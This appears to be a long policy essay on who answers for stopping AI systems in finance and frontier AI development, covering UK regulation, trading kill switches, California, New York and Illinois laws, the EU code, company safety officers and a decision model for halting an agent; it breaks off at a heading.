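The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has gone a little further for banks that have its permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, covers model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The PRA expects each of these banks to make one or more senior managers responsible for its whole framework for managing that risk, and to record this in those managers' statements of responsibilities.

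The senior manager answers for the framework, not for every output of every model. The framework includes a list of the models in use, ranked by importance, and independent validation, which is testing by people who did not build the model. If the tests expose serious flaws, the bank should consider restricting the model or forbidding its use for some purposes. The PRA expects the senior manager to take prompt remedial action when the bank's overall model risk is in danger of exceeding the level the board has accepted.

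A named person must therefore ensure that the bank can withdraw a bad model. But the process suits a credit-scoring model that has slowly become less accurate much better than it suits an agent that goes wrong overnight. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators think SS1/23 already applies to AI but acknowledge that firms need more clarity about how existing rules apply to generative and other advanced models. SS1/23 sets out expectations rather than binding rules, so a bank that falls short has not automatically broken a requirement, although the PRA could use the shortcoming as evidence that the bank broke a broader rule on managing risk.

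Many firms admit they do not fully understand the AI they use. Tom Mutton, a Bank of England director, told the Treasury Committee that only 34% of firms in a survey by the Bank and the FCA felt they fully understood their models' complexities. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said 46% had a partial understanding. Hall thought partial understanding could be enough where little was at stake, but that firms should have an almost complete understanding where the risk was material. He listed a kill switch among the ways to limit what a poorly understood model could do, and Mutton said certain critical applications would need safeguards of that kind. Neither proposed making kill switches compulsory across finance.

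### The kill function in algorithmic trading

Algorithmic trading is one part of finance where a kill switch is already compulsory. A trading algorithm automatically determines whether to place an order, when, and at what price. Under EU rules that took effect in January 2018, and that Britain kept after Brexit, an investment firm that trades this way must have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest.

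The same rules require someone designated by senior management to authorise an algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially changes it. The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk control function must both monitor it in real time, with alerts arriving within five seconds of the event. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or be able at all times to contact someone who does. They must also be able to contact the people responsible for each algorithm.

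The SM&CR adds personal liability. Firms must certify the people who approve trading algorithms and those with significant responsibility for checking that the algorithms comply with the rules. The duty of responsibility applies to the senior manager above them, who is responsible for the trading business.

Of existing rules, these come closest to making a named person responsible for stopping an automated system. In a trading firm, someone who can cancel the orders has to be within reach whenever the algorithm is running. This would have prevented some of the trouble in the retailer's complaints department, where the night engineer could stop the agent but nobody with the authority to do so was awake.

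The rules do not specify when anyone must use the kill function, however, and the senior manager who bears the liability need not be the person who can operate it. If the trader hesitates, the senior manager is liable only if the firm has broken a requirement and the manager failed to take reasonable steps, for example by setting no loss limits or by giving the trader reason to fear the consequences of stopping. The kill function does make such a case easier to prove, because a trading firm's manager cannot argue, as a manager with no means of stopping a system could, that stopping it was never a reasonable step.

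A halt is also unusually easy to require in trading, because the firm can set numerical limits in advance, see within seconds when an algorithm exceeds them, and usually cancel orders at little cost. But the kill function only cancels orders that are still waiting. It does not reverse completed trades, which nearly ruined the American broker Knight Capital in 2012. An insurer deciding whether to switch off its claims system faces a harder choice, because thousands of people may be waiting for money and the staff who used to handle claims by hand may have left.

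An AI model that places orders must have a kill function, like any other trading algorithm, but the same firm can run an AI system for complaints or lending without one. This is partly because the stakes differ, and Hall told the committee that AI is much riskier as a trading agent than as a research assistant. It is also because legislators wrote the trading rules after years of experience with machines that acted faster than people could follow.

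The government's plan to take certification out of the Act could soon weaken the link to named people a little. It could end the yearly certificate for those who approve trading algorithms, depending on what the regulators put in its place. The separate requirement for a kill function would remain.

### Whether ignorance is a defence

At the October 2025 hearing, the MP John Grady asked whether the FCA would create an AI post to make sure senior managers understood the risks. Geale doubted the post was needed and said that "I did not understand it" was not a defence. The Treasury Committee took up the issue in its report of 20 January 2026, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. The technology news site The Stack reported that Innovate Finance, a trade association for financial technology firms, had objected that requiring senior managers to show they understand and control risks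 conflicts directly with using models that nobody can explain.

But Geale had given managers an alternative by saying that they should understand what they are deploying "or" what they are seeking to achieve. The head of a claims department does not know how each of her staff reaches a decision, but she can define what a good decision looks like, check a sample and step in when the results are poor. She could supervise a model in much the same way. The FCA itself takes this approach. Geale told MPs that his supervisors are not coders and would not examine individual models, but can look at complaints, ombudsman cases and sales trends.

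That answers a good part of Innovate Finance's objection, at least for systems that make many similar decisions. It works less well for rare and severe failures, which a sample can easily miss. Problems also tend to show up in the results only after customers have been harmed. Geale conceded that the FCA would probably not spot a rogue piece of data going into a model and would depend on noticing odd outcomes later.

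Geale's statement about ignorance was also a regulator's opinion, not a ruling. Under the reasonable-steps test, managers who never asked how a tool worked would struggle to defend themselves, but those who asked, took advice and still could not have foreseen the failure might have a good defence. Geale said the FCA had taken enforcement action over high-cost short-term lending where a firm did not adequately understand its algorithm. When Grady asked about AI specifically, Geale knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm its management structures were inadequate.

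Addleshaw Goddard describes a hypothetical senior manager who approves an AI tool that has tested well, after hearing that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases because of technical limits that nobody can overcome. The manager's firm puts imperfect safeguards in place. Waiting times fall from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same result as before. In the other 5% of cases, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager was not personally culpable for approving the tool, but considers the matter arguable under the present regime.

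The hypothetical concerns the decision to start using the tool, but the duty of responsibility also covers letting a breach continue. If the tool handles 10,000 cases a month, it fails badly in about 500 of them. If complaints reveal the pattern after two weeks and the manager takes another month to act, about 500 more people suffer because of the delay, even if her original approval was reasonable. But switching the tool off would send the other 9,500 customers a month back to long waits. A reasonable manager who could tell which kinds of case were going wrong would probably take those away from the tool at once and leave it running for the rest.

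### The academic case for personal responsibility

Legal scholars had argued for Geale's position before he stated it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2021), Buckley, Zetzsche, Arner and Tang argued that the most effective way to regulate AI in finance is to make people personally responsible for it. They were addressing the "black box" problem, in which an AI system causes harm that nobody anticipated or noticed, because people cannot follow how it works or because it operates without them. They argued that personal responsibility regimes such as the SM&CR stop managers from using the machine as an excuse. To support the responsible managers, they proposed that firms investigate AI systems before using them, require a minimum level of explainability and set up committees to review them.

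Putting "the human in the loop" here means keeping a person answerable for the model, so that they have a reason to find out how it works before harm occurs. It does not mean that a person should approve every decision the model makes. The firm knows far more about its own systems than the regulator does, so it makes sense to place the incentive within the firm. Geale's evidence supports this. The FCA regulates about 50,000 firms, and he said that it could never be confident that everyone in them fully understood the risks.

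The claim that liability takes away the black-box excuse is less convincing, because a manager can still cite a model's opacity in her defence. If no competent manager could have predicted how the model would behave, the regulator must take that opacity into account. The question is then whether it was reasonable to use such a model at all, or to keep using it after it had behaved unexpectedly. That is a better question because the manager controls both choices, but her choices will sometimes have been reasonable.

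Addleshaw Goddard points out that detailed checks may be unrealistic when an outside supplier will not reveal how its proprietary tool works. A manager can refuse to buy such a tool, but that is harder if all her competitors use it.

The review committees could also work against the proposal's aim. Geale gave dedicated AI risk committees as an example of good practice, and they can provide expertise that a single manager lacks. But before 2008 bankers used collective decisions to avoid personal responsibility, and a manager who has a committee's approval may feel less need to act alone when the system goes wrong.

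No single manager can control some of the dangers. The Bank of England is studying whether AI agents that trade in financial markets might behave alike and make a crisis worse. Each firm's manager could act reasonably while the market as a whole collapsed, and personal liability would not give any of them a reason to prevent it.

### The reported chilling effect

Witnesses told the Treasury Committee that unclear regulation was having a "chilling effect" on the more advanced uses of AI in finance, according to The Stack. The law firm Burges Salmon thought it might limit "braver adoption". The FCA had acknowledged in June 2025 that firms worry about who is responsible for AI tools built by outside companies, and that this can make them reluctant to use such tools, especially under the SM&CR. In a speech on its 2025 priorities, the FCA also reported concerns that unclear governance frameworks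 might stop firms from innovating.

Other evidence suggests the effect is modest. A&O Shearman's *FCA and ICO collaborate to support responsible AI Innovation* (2025) describes a survey in which 20% of firms considered FCA regulations a constraint on adopting AI, compared with 33% for data protection. The FCA and the data protection regulator held a roundtable that May to find out more, and heard very little about specific regulations hindering adoption. The Treasury Committee found significant adoption, particularly among insurers and international banks. None of this measures what firms would have done without personal liability, and many of those who complained would benefit from lighter or clearer rules.

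Geale saw the same caution as a success. He told MPs that firms were adopting AI carefully, he thought, because an individual is ultimately responsible. Mutton said that about 70% of the AI uses in the joint survey were low-impact. If Geale is right, liability is already affecting decisions about whether to deploy AI, but we can infer little from this about decisions to stop using it. A manager who declines to buy a tool gives up a possible benefit, while one who stops a running system has to interrupt a service and explain why she approved it.

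### The regulators' answers in 2026

The Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were taking a "wait-and-see" approach and were not doing enough about the risks. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance the FCA expects from senior managers whose firms cause harm through AI. Some respondents to the 2022 discussion paper had asked for similar guidance.

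The replies came out on 16 April. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, the Treasury said existing rules already require firms to manage AI risks, and the Bank of England rejected the "wait-and-see" description. The Bank pointed to its model-risk principles, which it intended to build on during 2026, and said the Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. The FCA referred to a 2024 update explaining how the Consumer Duty and the SM&CR apply to AI. It committed to publishing examples of good and poor practice, but not to making new rules.

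In July the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a longer-term study by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, of how finance might change by 2030 as firms and customers hand more decisions to AI. Mills expects AI to go from assisting people to starting transactions and carrying out decisions within agreed limits, which affects what a firm must do to halt it. An employee can ignore AI that only gives advice, but if AI moves customers' money by itself, somebody has to interrupt transactions that are already under way, and may have to do so before anyone knows what went wrong.

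Mills expected the senior managers regime to come under increasing pressure as AI becomes more autonomous, and recommended a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation of the existing framework, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). One of his seven priorities was for the FCA to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt its regulation to it. The regime is unchanged for now, but A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* predicted that the FCA would clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

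The FCA published the promised examples on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026). They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep important services going when something breaks. In LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare their uses of AI with the examples and to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. Its key points include no definition of reasonable steps and no requirement to be able to stop a system. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, thought the FCA's paper did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

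Examples are still of some use to a senior manager. She can cite in her defence anything she did that the FCA had praised, and she will find it hard to claim that nobody warned her if she did something it had criticised. But she cannot work out from a list of practices how many bad outcomes should lead her to suspend a tool, or how long she may investigate first.

On 24 November the FCA added a page on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the page reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers when they use agents. This confirms who answers for an agent, which few lawyers had doubted, but leaves open what that person must do when the agent goes wrong. Neither the October paper nor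 the November page appears to define reasonable steps for AI or to extend anything like the trading rules' kill function to other systems.

Enforcement cases may eventually supply the definition. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers expect the FCA to crack down after it detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms. But cases take years and usually concern technology that firms have since replaced.

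The regime also applies only within the financial industry. The Treasury expected to decide during 2026 which technology suppliers to designate as critical third parties, a status that lets the financial regulators oversee the services these companies provide to the sector. Designation does not make a supplier's executives senior managers under the regime. An insurer's head of claims can stop her department from using a model, but the company that built it can keep running it for other customers.

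## Who answers for frontier AI models

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. American legislators came closest to making a named executive answer for such a model in 2024, with a California bill that would have required a way to shut the model down and a senior officer's signature. The bill failed, and later state laws penalise companies rather than executives.

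### California's perjury clause

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. As amended that April, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and models of similar ability. Before training one, a developer without an exemption had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the model, including every copy and derivative on computers the developer controlled. The developer also had to write a safety protocol describing the conditions that would require a shutdown, and designate senior personnel responsible for making sure that staff and contractors followed it.

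Every year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would certify under penalty of perjury that the developer was complying. In California, perjury carries up to four years in prison. The certificate would go to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and describe the model's hazardous capabilities and the risk that the protocol would not be enough to prevent harm.

A Sarbanes-Oxley certification covers a company's reports and the controls behind them, whereas this one would have covered how the company handled the model. Suppose a developer files its certificate every 1 March. In April its model meets one of its protocol's conditions for a shutdown, but the chief technology officer keeps it running because a large customer depends on it. The developer has broken the law, which requires it to follow its protocol as written, but the officer has not committed perjury. The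 following March she must admit the breach, refuse to sign or lie. Knowing this in April might persuade her to stop the model, though the next certificate is 11 months away and she may have left by then.

The April text also gave developers a reason to stop operating a model they had wrongly certified. A developer could claim an exemption by certifying, again under penalty of perjury, that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. If the certification was an honest mistake, the law would have treated the developer as compliant as long as it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full requirements. Executives often fear that halting a model will look like an admission of fault, but under this clause halting would have helped their legal defence.

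### The argument over prison

Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, claimed that software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their products. Wiener (2024) called this a scare tactic in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and neither are wrong predictions about a model.

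The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that the statements officers would have to swear to were inherently imprecise. An officer would have to decide which possible disasters to list and how large each might be, and would worry about prosecution for leaving one out. The firm predicted this would discourage AI development in California. It also expected lawyers to advise clients to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative.

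Wiener was right about the law. An officer who honestly underestimated a model would not have committed perjury, and prosecutors would have struggled to prove that she did not believe her own estimate. The threat of prison would therefore have added little to the certificate's claims about future harm. It would have mattered more for claims of fact, such as whether the shutdown mechanism existed or whether the developer had ignored one of its own conditions for using it. Andreessen Horowitz's point about lawyers is harder to dismiss, because a list of 200 risks protects the person who signs it and gives a regulator little idea of which ones to worry about.

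Wiener removed the penalty of perjury anyway, in a package of amendments dated 15 August, so the bill created no new criminal liability. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that developers would now send the attorney general "statements of compliance" instead of certifications, and that existing law on false documents would cover them. The same amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion as remedies a court could order.

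Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) doubted that losing the perjury clause would matter much, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convictions are even rarer. In practice, the clause mostly serves to impress on people that they should tell the truth. Some critics had worried that an ambitious prosecutor might use it against a company, but Brookings treated that as a separate question from whether honest mistakes were criminal. Even a rarely used penalty can make a signatory more careful, however. An officer facing a small chance of prison might have asked her engineers to demonstrate the shutdown before she signed.

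### What was left to sign

The legislature passed the bill on 29 August. The final *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept the requirements for a shutdown capability, designated senior personnel and a signature. It required developers to submit the first statement within 30 days of putting a model to use, and another every year. The signing officer had to explain how they had verified compliance, including the materials they had reviewed, the testing that supported the statement and any outsiders they had relied on. An officer who had only skimmed a summary would therefore have had to disclose that or give a false account.

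From 2026, an outside auditor would also have assessed the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". This would have partly addressed the problem of figureheads, because the auditor could have reported that the responsible person had no power to stop anything. The bill also required an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. At least once a quarter, the developer had to share these concerns with officers and directors whom they did not implicate. Top executives would have found it harder to say that nobody had told them, although a concern about a misbehaving model could still have taken up to three months to reach them.

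But the final bill set no penalty for the signatory or the designated personnel. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty from the company. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If the computing had cost $200 million, the first penalty could have reached $20 million.

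The bill also required developers to consider whether a full shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. This was sensible, since hospitals or power companies might depend on the model by then, but it also gave a reluctant executive a defensible reason to delay.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. He did not mention the officer's signature, and he agreed that "severe consequences for bad actors" should be clear and enforceable. The veto is therefore weak evidence that personal accountability was politically impossible. The August amendments are better evidence, because Wiener dropped the criminal penalty while trying to win over the bill's opponents.

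### New York's designated personnel

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with similar language. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a large developer to have a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. Among other things, the protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The developer had to publish the protocol, with any justified redactions, and give the attorney general access to a fuller copy.

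The Act provided for designated people but omitted the other two parts of an accountable-executive regime. Nobody had to sign anything, and the penalties, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, fell on the developer. The Act also did not require the designated people to have the authority to stop a model. An earlier New York State Senate draft would have required an outside auditor to examine their "empowerment", the same wording as in California's bill, but legislators removed the audit before the bill reached the governor.

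Hochul signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the whole article before it took effect and replaced it with one that applies from 1 January 2027.

The new text no longer requires large developers to designate senior personnel. The amendment, S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. One of the ten subjects the framework must cover is "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure the company carries out the rest. A developer could satisfy this by making one executive responsible or by setting up a committee.

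The new text requires a developer to give the state a first, second and third point of contact to receive inquiries from government bodies. A junior lawyer could fill this role, and the state will not publish the contacts' details. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. These owners may well have the power to stop a model, but the Act does not require them to use it.

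The amendment also removed the original Act's ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This may matter more than the loss of the designation, because such a ban could support a personal duty like the British one. The new Act instead penalises developers for failing to publish documents, making misleading statements, failing to report incidents or breaking their own frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

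A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and may write rules to implement it. The department's cybersecurity rules already require a financial firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer to sign a yearly compliance filing, and it might try to require something similar from AI developers. But the Act mentions reporting and publication requirements, not personal liability, so a signature required by rule would probably carry less weight than one backed by a statutory penalty.

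### California's second attempt and Illinois

New York took much of its new wording from California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal governance practices. It does not require an officer's certification, designated senior personnel or the ability to shut a model down. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the developer.

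SB 53 kept a version of the channel for employees' warnings. A large developer must let staff who work on catastrophic risk report concerns anonymously, give them monthly updates and pass the reports to its officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors do not have to act on a report, but a record that directors received one could be valuable evidence in a later lawsuit.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party Audits*, explain that the auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and must assess its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted report and, as in New York, give the state designated points of contact. The civil penalties of up to $1 million,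 then $3 million, fall on the developer. An auditor could find that nobody at a company knows who is authorized to stop a model, but the audit happens only once a year and the auditor would have to ask about this.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer in New York or Illinois must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Someone in the company must therefore decide quickly whether an event is serious enough to report. This may also prompt a decision about whether to stop the model, but a developer can report on time and leave the model running.

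AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument against telling developers exactly how to test a model, but a less persuasive one against making them name an accountable executive. A law can make a person responsible for an outcome without prescribing the method, as the British regime does for banks, whose products also change.

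### The European code's division of responsibility

The EU has gone further in describing who should be responsible, but in a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to defining responsibilities at every level of the organisation for "systemic risks", roughly those that could cause large-scale harm.

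The code divides responsibility for risk management into four parts. A board committee or another independent body oversees it. Executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, are responsible for those risks and manage the response to serious incidents. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not also run the core business. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that risk management works and reports to the oversight body. The company must give all of these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

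Unlike a single AI officer, the executives who own the risks already control the models. But they also have the most to lose from a halt, because it would delay their own research or product, which is presumably why the code adds a monitor who does not share those incentives. The owner and the monitor could each wait for the other to act, as the insurer's managers might over the rejected flood claims. The code does not settle who makes the final decision on a halt.

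It also does not make any of these people personally liable. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the company that provides a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An executive who put off a halt could therefore cost the company billions and be dismissed for it, but she would owe the Commission nothing.

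### Safety officers inside the companies

Because the laws leave internal governance to the developers, the nearest thing to a named accountable executive is a post that a developer has created for itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company has revised the policy several times. Under the May 2025 version, the officer had to approve relevant decisions to train or deploy models, oversee how the company carried out the policy, receive reports that it was breaking the policy, and promptly tell the board about serious breaches. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, held the post at that time.

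That version gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, what they had decided. Since both had to decide, the officer arguably had a veto, but the policy had no rule for what would happen if they disagreed. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust.

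The post gave its holder responsibility and a good deal of authority but left his incentives mostly unchanged. The policy set no personal penalty for an officer who failed to stop a model, though he risked his job and reputation. A co-founder also has a large stake in the company, so a disaster would cost him a great deal, but so might an unnecessary halt while competitors carried on.

OpenAI has given a comparable power to a committee. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that its board's Safety and Security Committee could require safety measures, including halting a model's release. The committee's chair at the time, Zico Kolter, was a Carnegie Mellon professor, not a company executive. Outsiders have less reason to protect a product launch, but they rely on staff to tell them about problems and cannot watch a system hour by hour.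 Power over releases also does not obviously cover a model the company is still testing internally, as OpenAI was doing in July 2026.

The new state laws give such posts some indirect legal force. New York can penalise a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework that no model will run without a safety officer's approval, overruling the officer could be a violation, even though no statute requires the post. But a developer may change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law may also encourage developers to promise less, because a developer that leaves an officer's veto out of its framework does not violate the framework by overruling the officer.

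### The responsible corporate officer

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, American courts can already convict an executive of certain offences if she had the power to prevent or correct her company's violation and did not do so. Prosecutors need not prove that she took part in the violation or knew about it, and she need not have been designated as responsible or have signed anything. The doctrine comes from food and drug law, where Congress decided that the public could not protect itself from contaminated products.

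The Supreme Court established the responsible corporate officer doctrine in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. After it shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs, a jury convicted him but not the company. The Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, holding that the offence covered anyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal transaction. It declined to define that share and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

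*United States v. Park* (1975) is closer to the problem of deferral. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told him about insanitary conditions at a warehouse in Philadelphia. Inspectors then found rodents at a Baltimore warehouse, and the FDA wrote to him about it in January 1972. Park consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who said the Baltimore manager was investigating and would correct the problem. Park testified that he did not think he could have done anything more constructive. When inspectors returned that March, conditions had improved but there were still signs of rodents.

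A jury convicted Park, who was fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority "either to prevent in the first instance, or promptly to correct" the violation, and that he had failed to do so. Delegating the work to apparently dependable subordinates did not protect him, particularly as he already had notice from the trouble in Philadelphia that the system was unreliable.

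The words "promptly to correct" extend an executive's duty to violations already under way, much as "or continuing" does in the British duty of responsibility, but the American test is harsher. A British regulator must prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. Under *Park*, an executive can argue in her defence that she was powerless to prevent or correct the violation, and if she raises some evidence of this, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Court wanted "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", but not the impossible. The defence should protect a liability sponge, because an executive without authority could not have stopped the violation.

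The penalties can be more serious than Park's. A first offence under the food and drug statute carries up to a year in prison. Austin DeCoster, who owned an Iowa egg company, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer, pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers after a 2010 salmonella outbreak. Each received three months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. They did not admit knowing that the eggs were contaminated, but the trial judge found that they knew or should have known about the unsafe conditions. Critics object that prison is too severe for an offence that requires no proof of intent.

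The responsible corporate officer doctrine can make an executive liable only if there is an underlying offence. It best suits statutes that protect public welfare and do not require prosecutors to prove a guilty mind. Congress has written it into some other laws, including the Clean Water Act, which expressly lets prosecutors charge a responsible corporate officer. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on civil penalties against developers, so prosecutors have no obvious offence to charge an executive with.

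A legislature could make it a crime to keep running an AI model that has become too dangerous, but it would first have to define the violation. US food law forbids companies to hold food in insanitary conditions, whether or not anyone falls ill, and inspectors can see rodents in a warehouse. No equally clear test exists for when a model has become too dangerous to run. The deployment ban that New York repealed depended on "unreasonable risk", and a criminal court applying that standard would have to decide what it meant while experts disagreed about the model. A legislature could more easily make it an offence to keep running a model after it had met a shutdown condition that the developer had written down in advance. Prosecutors could then charge whoever had the power to stop the model and did not, although developers would have a strong reason to write conditions that their models would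 never meet.

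## Why liability might or might not bring a halt forward

The threat of punishment makes it riskier for an executive to let a dangerous system run, but stopping the system can also harm her seriously, and usually sooner. A simple model shows how large and how likely a penalty would have to be to change her decision.

### One executive's choice

Suppose an executive runs an AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices for thousands of companies. Her engineers notice a few payments to accounts they cannot identify. The cause may be a harmless clerical error, or the agent may be about to send large sums to the wrong people. She can switch the agent off while they investigate, or let it run.

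Let p be the chance that letting it run causes serious harm, and q the chance that a regulator or court punishes her if it does. S is what the punishment would cost her, including lost earnings and any fine. K is what she would lose by ordering a halt that proved unnecessary, such as a bonus or her board's confidence.

If she lets the agent run, she can expect to lose p × q × S on average. If she stops it, there is a chance of 1 − p that nothing was wrong, so she can expect to lose (1 − p) × K. Stopping is the cheaper choice for her when:

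p > K / (K + qS)

Say K is £200,000 and S is £1m. If the chance of punishment is 2%, then qS is £20,000, and she halts the agent only if she thinks the chance of disaster is above 200,000 divided by 220,000, or 91%. If the chance of punishment is 50%, that threshold falls to 29%.

Suppose the halt would cost society £10m in total and the harm would come to £1bn. Substituting these amounts for K and qS gives a threshold of about 1%. The table uses the same formula throughout, and all the figures are illustrative.

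| Situation | q | S | K | She halts if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment unlikely | 2% | £1m | £200,000 | 91% |
| Punishment likely | 50% | £1m | £200,000 | 29% |
| Punishment likely, needless halts cheap for her | 50% | £1m | £20,000 | 4% |
| Blame shared equally among five people | 10% each | £1m | £200,000 | 67% |
| Very large penalty, needless halts cheap for her | 50% | £20m | £20,000 | 0.2% |
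| Society as a whole | – | – | – | 1% |

Only the ratio of K to qS matters, so halving what a needless halt costs her has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Because the harm is 100 times the cost of the halt, qS would have to be about 100 times K for her threshold to match society's. That means an expected penalty of £20m if K is £200,000, or £2m if K is £20,000. Both are far below £1bn because the penalty has to outweigh only what she personally loses by stopping.

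Regulators have punished few people under the British regime, so a low q is plausible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that thousands of people may contribute to an AI system, making it hard to pinpoint a decision-maker, which is another reason to expect a low q. Naming someone in advance should raise q, although a regulator would still have to prove the rest of its case.

The row about shared blame shows how diffusion of responsibility can arise even among people who calculate their own interests. If five executives could each stop the agent and all think the chance of harm is 40%, none of them stops it, although any of them would if solely answerable. This is because each would bear only a fifth of the blame for harm, while whoever gives the order bears all the consequences of halting. In practice the five would probably disagree about the risk, which helps a little, because only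 one of them needs to be alarmed enough to stop the agent.

The problem comes from dividing the blame, not from the number of people. If each of the five separately faced a 50% chance of punishment, each would have a threshold of 29%. Braithwaite (2022) argues in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* that everyone responsible for a corporate crime should answer for it, including executives, company units, auditors and the company itself. But he wants most of that accountability to take forms other than punishment, so S would often be small.

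The executive may also lose money over a halt that was needed, which the formula ignores. If she stops the agent in time, the disaster never happens and her colleagues may conclude that she overreacted. Suppose she loses K whether or not the halt was needed. She then stops the agent only when p exceeds K divided by qS. With a 50% chance of punishment, her threshold rises from 29% to 40%. With a 2% chance, she never stops the agent, even if she is sure of disaster, because she would lose £200,000 to avoid an expected penalty of £20,000.

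Arlen and Kornhauser argue that people care about others and about seeming ethical, as well as about their own gains and losses, but usually decide quickly and find ways to justify what suits them. People tend to feel less guilt when they share responsibility for a harmful decision, so naming one person might deter that person through guilt as well as fear of punishment. Evidence cited in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) suggests that a likely small penalty deters people more than an unlikely large one with the same average loss. In the formula, a 50% chance of losing £1m is equivalent to a 2% chance of losing £25m, because both average £500,000. If that evidence is right, a legislature would do better to make punishment more likely than harsher.

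### Four ways to change the decision

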